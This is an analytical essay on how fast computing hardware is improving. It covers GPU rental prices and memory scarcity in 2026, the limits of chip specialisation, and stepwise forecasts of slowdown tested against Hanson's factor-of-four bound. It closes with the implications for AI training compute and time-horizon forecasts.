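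Comparing the rents of different chips on one day does not show how fast hardware is improving, because if a newer chip were much better value, renters would abandon the older one until its owners cut the price. In early September 2026, the trading platform Ornn listed the H100 at $3.28 an hour, the H200 at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations as the H100 and cost 2.1 times as much to rent, so a dollar bought only about 10 percent more operations on the B200.

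Renters value memory as well as arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, but its memory is larger and about 43 percent faster. Renters paid 39 percent more for it, a difference that Epoch's measure would not capture at all.

### Scarcity and technical progress

The rental price of an H100 rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. The chip did not change in that time, so the rise can't reflect its technology. Tracking the price of one chip model is the simplest way to isolate the effect of scarcity. At 49 percent growth a year, a rise of that size cancels nearly ten months of progress for a renter.

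Rising memory prices contributed to the scarcity. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of server memory were heading for four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the cost of parts had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or cancelled purchases, which left fewer servers to rent and pushed rental prices up further.

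AI chips helped cause the memory shortage. High-bandwidth memory takes about four times the wafer area of ordinary memory of the same capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). As manufacturers moved production to it, they made less of other kinds of memory. Contract prices for ordinary memory rose by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected another 58 to 63 percent in the second, which would triple the price in half a year.

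In August 2026, Fortune carried a Bloomberg report, citing unnamed sources, that servers with Nvidia's chips would in many cases cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A 15 percent rise would cancel about four months of progress at Epoch's rate.

The next generation may bring a larger change. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips costs $7.8 million, compared with $3.99 million for a GB300 rack, as Narahari (2026) reports in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* for Akash, a company that sells GPU rentals. At those prices, the new rack has to do almost twice as much work to match the GB300 rack's work per dollar. Memory accounts for about $1.6 million of the increase, but some of that pays for added capacity, since the main processors in the new rack have 54 trillion bytes of memory, compared with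 17 trillion in the earlier GB200 rack. If the estimate mainly covers this memory, the price per byte rose by about 70 percent, and the rest of the increase paid for the extra bytes.

Rental prices kept rising for most of 2026, though the indexes differ on how much. Ornn's B200 price rose 120 percent between January and late October, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Silicon Data's price for the same chip rose from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The difference in periods is probably too small to explain the gap. Andreessen Horowitz also has a stake in the subject, since its cryptocurrency fund led an investment round in Ornn, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch*. Measures can differ even for one chip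 in a single week. In one week of October, a transaction index put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes's *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Rents for the newest chips fell in November. An index from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing, put Nvidia's B300 at $7.19 an hour, down from $7.72 at the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The American government had announced restrictions on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers for their spare machines. The change in the rules lowered the price by 7 percent in a few weeks, with no change in the hardware.

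Prices in some private deals fell much further. An unnamed executive claimed that prices on some multi-year contracts had dropped by 30 to 40 percent in weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*. SpaceX cut its rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. SemiAnalysis measured a 10 percent fall in B300 and GB300 contract prices in November. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising sharply for large, well-connected ones, according to IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达 GB300 算力，专供 Grok 推理*. His company rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in that view. In late November, the H100 still rented for nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

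Current rents and server prices, including the part due to scarcity, are the right figures for planning a 2027 project, but they should carry little weight in a forecast for 2040, because memory makers can build factories and high profits attract competitors. Long-term forecasts should treat price cuts with the same caution. If competition lowered Nvidia's gross margin from 75 to 50 percent, its prices would halve and price-performance would double, but that gain could not be repeated every two years.

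### How far specialisation can go

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Thompson and Spanuth argue that specialised chips spread because general-purpose processors stopped improving quickly. In an interview, *The End of Moore’s Law and the Future of Computers* (Pethokoukis and Thompson, 2022), Thompson compares choosing between a specialised chip now and a better general-purpose processor later to choosing between a screwdriver today and a much better Swiss Army knife in four years. Waiting four years brought a fivefold gain when processors improved by 52 percent a year, but it brings only a 15 percent gain at 3.5 percent a year, the rate he cites for recent processors.

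The same rates determine how long a company can profit from designing its own chip. A chip that starts out ten times as fast as general-purpose processors keeps its lead for five and a half years if those processors get 52 percent faster each year. It keeps its lead for 27 years at 9 percent, the rate Hennessy and colleagues now give, and for 67 years at 3.5 percent. A specialised design can therefore pay for itself with far fewer customers than before.

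Thompson and Spanuth worry that the move to specialised chips will slow progress for users who still depend on general-purpose processors. Those processors improved quickly partly because everybody bought them, which paid for the next generation. As the largest customers leave, less money remains for improvements that the others would share. Programs that have too few users to justify a specialised chip, or that do work such a chip can't speed up, are left with slower gains.

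Thompson also regards the gain from specialisation as a single step, followed at most by small refinements. He mentions Nvidia's claim that specialisation brought about a hundredfold improvement, which equals only 13 years of doubling every two years. Dally's figures support him on instruction overhead, which is already down to about a fifth of the energy of a matrix instruction. Eliminating it completely would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.27.

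In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) reach a similar conclusion from older chips. They divide the improvement from one chip to another by the improvement expected from better transistors alone, and attribute the rest to design. Bitcoin mining is the clearest case because the calculation never changes. Mining chips improved roughly 500-fold per unit of area, but transistors accounted for about 300-fold, which leaves less than a factor of two for design. They infer that gains from specialisation will dwindle when transistors stop improving. They found larger design gains in neural networks, where both the calculations and the circuits were newer.

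One reply is that AI differs from Bitcoin because developers can change the calculation to suit the chip. They have changed number formats, removed parameters and redesigned whole models, and each change gives chip designers something new to exploit. Matrix arithmetic also has wider uses than it first appears. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from a neural network alongside its conventional simulation. When researchers can recast a problem this way, it benefits from the faster gains in AI chips without needing a specialised chip of its own.

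Nvidia made Blackwell with nearly the same manufacturing process as the H100, so comparing the two helps show how much design contributes. A GB200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as an H100 and does 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second. Design therefore added no performance per transistor at a fixed number format, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff would predict. Epoch's figures imply that the GB200 costs only about 1.4 times as much, so buyers still got more transistors for their money, because of cheaper production, a lower margin on each transistor, or both.

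The gains from specialisation appear in short number formats. The GB300 does 7.6 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 does 8-bit ones, with about 2.6 times as many transistors. Only two halvings remain, from four bits to two and from two to one, and models lose more accuracy with each. If each halving doubled the speed, as past ones have on Nvidia's chips, the two together would make chips four times as fast.

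## Combining the slowdowns and testing the factor of four

Since 2023, AI chips have improved at about the traditional pace of Moore's law, while improvement in single processors has slowed almost fivefold. A forecast of useful gains therefore depends on the measure chosen, as well as the dates and sizes of the slowdowns.

### A stepwise forecast

The forecaster first chooses a measure, such as price-performance on a fixed set of programs, and a baseline doubling time for it. She then divides the future into periods and gives each one a slowdown factor relative to the baseline. If the baseline doubling time is $D$ years, and period $i$ lasts $y_i$ years with slowdown factor $f_i$, the total number of doublings is

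$$N = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{D f_i},$$

and capability grows by a factor of $2^N$. The last step is to attach a range of uncertainty to the result.

In a hypothetical example that starts in 2013 with a two-year baseline, parallel computing has already slowed growth by a factor of 1.4. 3D chips raise the total slowdown to a factor of 2 in 2023, and reversible computing raises it to 4 in 2035. The dates roughly follow Hanson, but the individual factors are only illustrative, since he gave none.

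| Period | Slowdown factor | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2023 | 1.4 | 2.8 years | 3.6 |
| 2023–2035 | 2 | 4 years | 3.0 |
| 2035–2063 | 4 | 8 years | 3.5 |

That makes about 10 doublings by 2063, a gain of about 1,100 times. Without the slowdown there would be 25 doublings, a gain of 34 million times. With the slowdown, the 25th doubling comes after about 170 years, within the 200 years that Hanson allowed on Overcoming Bias.

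The average slowdown over the half century is only 2.5, because growth stays above its final rate until 2035. Hanson's bound could apply to the average or to the final rate. If growth slowed eightfold in 2035, the final rate would break the bound, but the average slowdown to 2063 would still be only 3. His wording, that the rate won't "slow down by more than a factor of four", fits the final rate better.

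The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Doublings by 2063 | Gain | Years to the 25th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 1,100 | 169 |
| No slowdown until 2023 | 11.5 | 2,900 | 158 |
| No 3D step (1.4 until 2035, then 2.8) | 12.9 | 7,400 | 118 |
| Last step in 2030 | 9.4 | 700 | 174 |
| Last step in 2045 | 11.3 | 2,600 | 159 |
| No growth from 2035 to 2045, then a factor of 4 | 8.8 | 450 | 179 |
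| Final factor of 3 | 11.2 | 2,400 | 133 |
| Final factor of 8 | 8.3 | 320 | 317 |

The dates have only a modest effect. Delaying the last step by a year adds an eighth of a doubling, or about 9 percent. A ten-year standstill, which could happen if ordinary chips reached their energy limit before reversible ones were worth buying, would remove only 1.25 doublings. The final factor has a similar effect by 2063 but matters most in the longer forecast, where it moves the 25th doubling by almost two centuries.

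The baseline doubling time matters more than any of these. With the same slowdowns, a baseline of 1.5 years gives 13.4 doublings, or an 11,000-fold gain, while a baseline of three years gives 6.7 doublings, or about a 100-fold gain.

### When slowdown factors multiply

Slowdown factors multiply when each one reduces the growth rate left by the one before. Suppose a parallel program runs 1.64 times as fast each time the hardware doubles, which is a slowdown factor of 1.4. If reversible computing then makes the hardware take twice as long to double, the program gets the same gain half as often, so the combined factor is 1.4 × 2 = 2.8.

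Slowdowns don't multiply when they apply to separate sources of growth. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) splits the performance gain of each chip generation before 2000 into two parts. Clock frequency rose about 1.4-fold, and better designs, using twice as many transistors, added another factor of about 1.41. Each supplied about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If both had slowed to half their former rates, the total growth rate would also have halved. Multiplying the two factors of two would wrongly give a fourfold slowdown.

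When one part of the machine limits a program's speed, only the slowdown in that part matters. If growth in arithmetic speed slows by a factor of two and growth in memory bandwidth by a factor of three, growth in the speed of a memory-limited program slows by a factor of three, not six.

The easiest mistake when combining slowdowns is to count one cause twice. In Flamm's tests with several copies of a program, growth slowed by a factor of 2.2, which already includes the effects of slower gains in energy efficiency. Multiplying 2.2 by the slowdown of about 1.7 in energy efficiency gives 3.7, almost all of the factor of four that Hanson allows, even though both slowdowns largely come from the failure of Dennard scaling. The 3D step in the worked example has the same problem, because stacking partly makes up for slower shrinking.

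### Steps or a smooth decline

Hanson expected growth to slow in discrete steps, but the measurements don't clearly show any. Hennessy and colleagues report a separate growth rate for each of several periods, so single-processor speed would appear to slow in steps even if the slowdown were gradual. The Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) fits a straight line to 9,161 results on the 2017 SPEC integer benchmark. The line rises by about 1.1 points a year, which is an 11 percent gain for a machine scoring 10 points but only 5.5 percent for one scoring 20, so percentage growth slows gradually, without steps. Over the seven years of data, though, a straight line would be hard to distinguish from a gentle exponential curve.

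Zhang proposes a formula for a smooth slowdown. The logarithm of performance or transistor density grows in proportion to $t/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of years since 1943. Differentiating gives a growth rate proportional to

$$\frac{\ln t - 1}{(\ln t)^2}.$$

The formula's growth rate declines too slowly to match Zhang's own account of the history. He says the doubling time for density rose from two years in 1975 to more than three by 2022, so the growth rate fell by over a third. The formula gives a fall of 14 percent. It also implies a fall of only 8 percent between 2013 and 2063, so a forecaster who trusted it would expect almost no further slowing.

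Long exponential trends may consist of overlapping S-curves, to which successive innovations contribute, as *The real cost of sequencing* describes. Gray similarly wrote that the industry had kept doubling by "inventing its way around each successive barrier". The trend pauses if one innovation arrives late, and slows smoothly if the gaps between innovations gradually lengthen. Which happens depends more on future inventions than on the curve that fits the past.

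A fifty-year forecast changes little if growth slows steadily instead of in steps. Suppose growth starts at the same rate as in the worked example and slows by 2.1 percent a year, reaching a quarter of the baseline rate in 2063. Capability doubles 11 times by then, one more than in the stepwise case.

After that, growth in the stepwise forecast continues at one doubling every eight years, while in the smooth forecast the rate keeps falling and the total never exceeds 17 doublings. Hanson's claim about 200 years therefore holds only if the slowdowns eventually stop.

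### Error bands from past forecasts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to calculate how wrong a forecast of technology costs is likely to be. They model the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves the expected cost higher in every later year. In a forecast based on a fitted trend line, costs return to the line instead.

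If a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ yearly changes and looks $\tau$ years ahead, the variance of the error is approximately

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and it eventually dominates because a small mistake in the rate affects every year of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer hardware. Starting from many past dates, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. Faster or slower progress than average tended to continue into the next year, and a version of the model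 that allows for this fitted well.

For transistors, they estimated from 38 years of data that costs fell at a rate of 0.50 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. If that trend continued for 50 years, costs would fall by a factor of about 70 billion. After the correction for runs of good and bad years, one standard deviation is a factor of 35 in either direction.

This band leaves hardly any room for the slowdown that Hanson had in mind. A result two standard deviations worse than expected would mean a slowdown factor of only 1.4, and a factor of four would be more than five standard deviations away. But this is no reason to trust his bound, because the model assumes that the drift stays the same for 50 years, which is the point in question. The historical test did include technologies whose trends changed, but it stopped at 20 years, and beyond 11 years there was some evidence that progress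 was slower than forecast.

The method works better if the drift comes from a stepwise forecast and only the shocks come from the historical data. With the transistor figure for $K$ and the same correction, one standard deviation after 50 years is about a factor of ten. The worked example's gain of 1,100 times then has a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 100 to 11,000 times.

The range may be too wide, because Farmer and Lafond found that slowly improving technologies fluctuate less. Their fitted relationship gives yearly shocks of about 0.13 for a technology improving at the example's average rate, which narrows the range to between 320 and 3,700. Neither range includes uncertainty about the slowdown factors. A forecaster can add this uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with different dates and factors.

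### Wright's law

A time trend gives no reason why progress should slow. Wright's law does, because it links costs to production. It comes from a 1936 study of aeroplanes by Theodore Wright, and it holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

$$\text{cost} = Bx^{-w},$$

where $x$ is everything the industry has produced so far, and $B$ and $w$ are constants. If cumulative production grows at a rate $r$, cost falls at a rate $wr$.

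*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared this law with five alternatives, using 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with a simple exponential trend close behind. A formula based on annual production, which represents economies of scale, did worse on short-range forecasts. Another formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the paper dropped it from the comparison.

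The first two methods perform similarly because production usually grew exponentially, and costs then fall exponentially under either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that if production grows at a constant rate, the forecast errors of the two methods also have the same variance. Data from such periods can't show whether costs fall because of experience or simply with time.

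The difference matters when production growth slows. Suppose cumulative production has been growing at a rate of 0.70 a year and $w$ is 0.5, so that cost halves every two years. If cumulative production then grows at a quarter of that rate, cost also falls at a quarter of its earlier rate, which is Hanson's factor of four with no change in the technology. If annual production instead stops growing altogether, cumulative production rises only 36-fold over the next 50 years and cost falls only sixfold, an average slowdown by a factor of almost ten.

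Hanson's list of hardware changes includes nothing like this limit. The limit could affect every kind of chip, because buyers can't keep increasing their spending faster than the economy grows.

Recent data on AI chips are a poor test. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, roughly half the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Price-performance improved little until mid-2024 and a lot afterwards, whereas Wright's law might suggest that the gains would slow. But cumulative production changes more gradually than quarterly sales, and the timing of one new chip generation could hide any effect of slower sales growth.

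Counting production as computing power is also somewhat circular, because a better chip raises measured production even if factories make no more chips. Lafond and colleagues point out that causation can also run from prices to production, since lower prices increase sales.

### The measured slowdowns

The table compares the slowdowns in several measures. Most of the doubling times come from series with different baselines, so the factors can't be ranked against each other.

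| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time | Slowdown factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one processor | 1.7 years (1986–2003) | 8.0 years (since 2015) | 4.9 | Hennessy and colleagues |
| The same, on their older estimate of 3.5 percent a year | 1.7 years | 20 years | 12 | Hennessy and colleagues |
| Several copies of a program | 1.4 years (1995–2000) | 3.2 years (2013–2016) | 2.2 | Flamm |
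| Computations per joule at peak output | 1.57 years (1946–2009) | 2.7 years (after 2000) | 1.7 | Koomey |
| Transistor density | 2 years (Moore's 1975 forecast) | Over 3 years (2022) | Over 1.5 | Zhang |
| Planned logic density | 2 years (traditional pace) | 7 years (2026–2038) | 3.5 | imec |
| AI chip price-performance, Gray's baseline | 1 year (1985–1999) | 1.7 years (2023–2025) | 1.7 | Gray, Epoch AI |
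| AI chip price-performance, two-year baseline | 2 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 | Epoch AI |

Only single-processor speed has slowed by more than a factor of four. The factor of 12 depends on an estimate that Hennessy and colleagues have since raised to 9 percent a year, and the factor of 4.9 depends on an unusually fast baseline. At 9 percent a year, speed doubles about every eight years, which is almost exactly four times a two-year doubling time. So anyone whose work can't use more than one processor has already reached or passed Hanson's bound. But his claim was about computing in general, and other users can run many programs at once.

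Logic density could be the next measure to slow by more than a factor of four. Its factor of 3.5 assumes that imec's roadmap stays on schedule, and a five-year delay to the final node would raise it to five. Useful gains might still stay within that limit, because designers can compensate with better packaging or more specialised circuits, as they have in AI chips.

One composite measure shows no slowdown. Sun, Narayana and colleagues (2016), in *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications*, divide a computer's instructions per second by the product of its delay, energy use, volume and an economic cost term. They find that the result doubled every year from 1946 to 2016.

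That doesn't mean users gained twice as much every year. The ratio's growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its five parts. A computer that became 15 percent better on each part would double its score, but no user would find it twice as useful. A faster clock also counts more than once, since it increases instructions per second and reduces delay. The cost term appears to assume that prices fall at a steady exponential rate. If so, it can't show a slowdown.

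The AI-chip figures cover too short a period to judge a fifty-year claim. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* fits its trend to only 12 quarters. If AI chips fluctuated as much as transistor prices did in Farmer and Lafond's data, three years of data would determine the long-run growth rate only to within about 0.14 a year. Epoch estimates a rate of 0.40, but the true rate could then easily be 0.26 (a doubling time of 2.7 years) or 0.54 (1.3 years). Epoch's published confidence interval is narrower, probably because fitting a trend line treats shocks as temporary.

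A longer record is more useful for testing the average-rate version of Hanson's bound. With a baseline doubling time of two years, an average slowdown of four requires 6.25 doublings between 2013 and 2063. Epoch's comparison of Nvidia's P100 with the GB300 shows a 37-fold gain in price-performance between 2016 and 2025, or 5.2 doublings in nine years. At a fixed 16-bit format, the gain is about 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings. AI chips would need only one or two more doublings by 2063 to stay within the bound on average, though their final rate could still break it.

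Single processors are much closer to slowing by more than a factor of four. At the rates Hennessy and colleagues report, single-processor speed has risen only 3.2-fold since 2013. To reach 6.25 doublings by 2063, it has to keep growing by about 9 percent a year for another 37 years.

The worked example predicts a 20-fold gain from 2013 to 2026, far more than single processors achieved. But it predicts only an eightfold gain from 2016 to 2025, when the price-performance of AI chips rose 37-fold. No single set of slowdown factors could describe both single processors and AI chips.

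### What a slowdown would do to AI training

According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them about 3.5-fold. Chip price-performance has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance supplies about a quarter of the growth in training computation:

$$\frac{\ln 1.49}{\ln 5} = \frac{0.40}{1.61} \approx 0.25.$$

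If price-performance grew at a quarter of its current rate, it would rise by about 10 percent a year. Training computation would still grow 3.7-fold a year if spending kept growing as before. Over five years, it would increase about 700-fold instead of 3,100-fold.

The effect gets larger as spending growth slows.

| Yearly growth in spending | Computation with today's hardware trend | Computation with hardware gains slowed fourfold | Reduction in growth rate |
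|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | 5-fold | 3.7-fold | 19% |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 2.2-fold | 27% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 37% |
| None | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold | 75% |

Some developers are still increasing their budgets very quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. But if spending grew even 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $276 trillion in ten years, more than twice the yearly output of the world economy. A forecaster looking two years ahead can almost ignore Hanson's slowdown, but over thirty years it would account for much of the difference between a high forecast and a low one.

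Better hardware also accounts for only a small part of the fall in the price of using AI. Based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures for open-weight models and science questions, if hardware gains slowed fourfold and algorithms improved as before, the price would fall 3.8-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

Chip sales can also understate growth in useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Better memory, connections and software could all have contributed, and a price-performance series based on peak speed includes none of them.

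### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Algorithms may not improve as fast as before, because researchers need computing power to test new ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model around this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

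In the model, the horizon $Y$ depends on training computation $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, $A$. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $E$ is the computing power used for experiments. A larger $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find more quickly, and $\lambda$ measures the return to extra experiments. If $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. Suppose that training and experiments also keep constant shares of total computing power, and let $\gamma$ be the percentage gain in the horizon from 1 percent more training computation. Then

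$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of computing power}.$$

Whitfill and colleagues argue that $\gamma$ must have been constant, because both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025. If it stays constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the horizon.

They checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon, or 95 percent when they also corrected for how efficiently each model used its computation. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the test as decisive. Most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off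 somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and then holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate. Computing growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, four years later than under the simple trend. For one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. There are some signs of diminishing returns to computation in the largest models. If returns do diminish, the delays get longer, and one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

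The assumption most open to challenge is that computing power limits experiments, rather than the number or skill of researchers. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers. In that version, halving the growth of computing power reduced horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, assuming OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. Because it assumes the researchers are human, it doesn't test what would happen if AI systems replaced them.

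These delays come entirely from slower spending, because the forecast assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. A hardware slowdown would lengthen them. If training computation grew 3.7-fold a year instead of fivefold, and total computing power slowed in the same proportion, the model would predict that the horizon doubles every 8.6 months instead of every seven. Once spending growth had slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same hardware slowdown would reduce horizon growth by 37 percent.

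Recent data already fit the proportional relationship less well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and a correction in March lowered recent horizons by at most 20 percent, too little to restore the seven-month pace. Epoch's estimate of growth in training computation stayed at about fivefold a year. Computing power used for experiments may have grown faster, or developers may have found training methods that get more from each operation. If better methods explain the acceleration, slower hardware would delay AI progress by less than the model predicts, at least until those methods stop improving.
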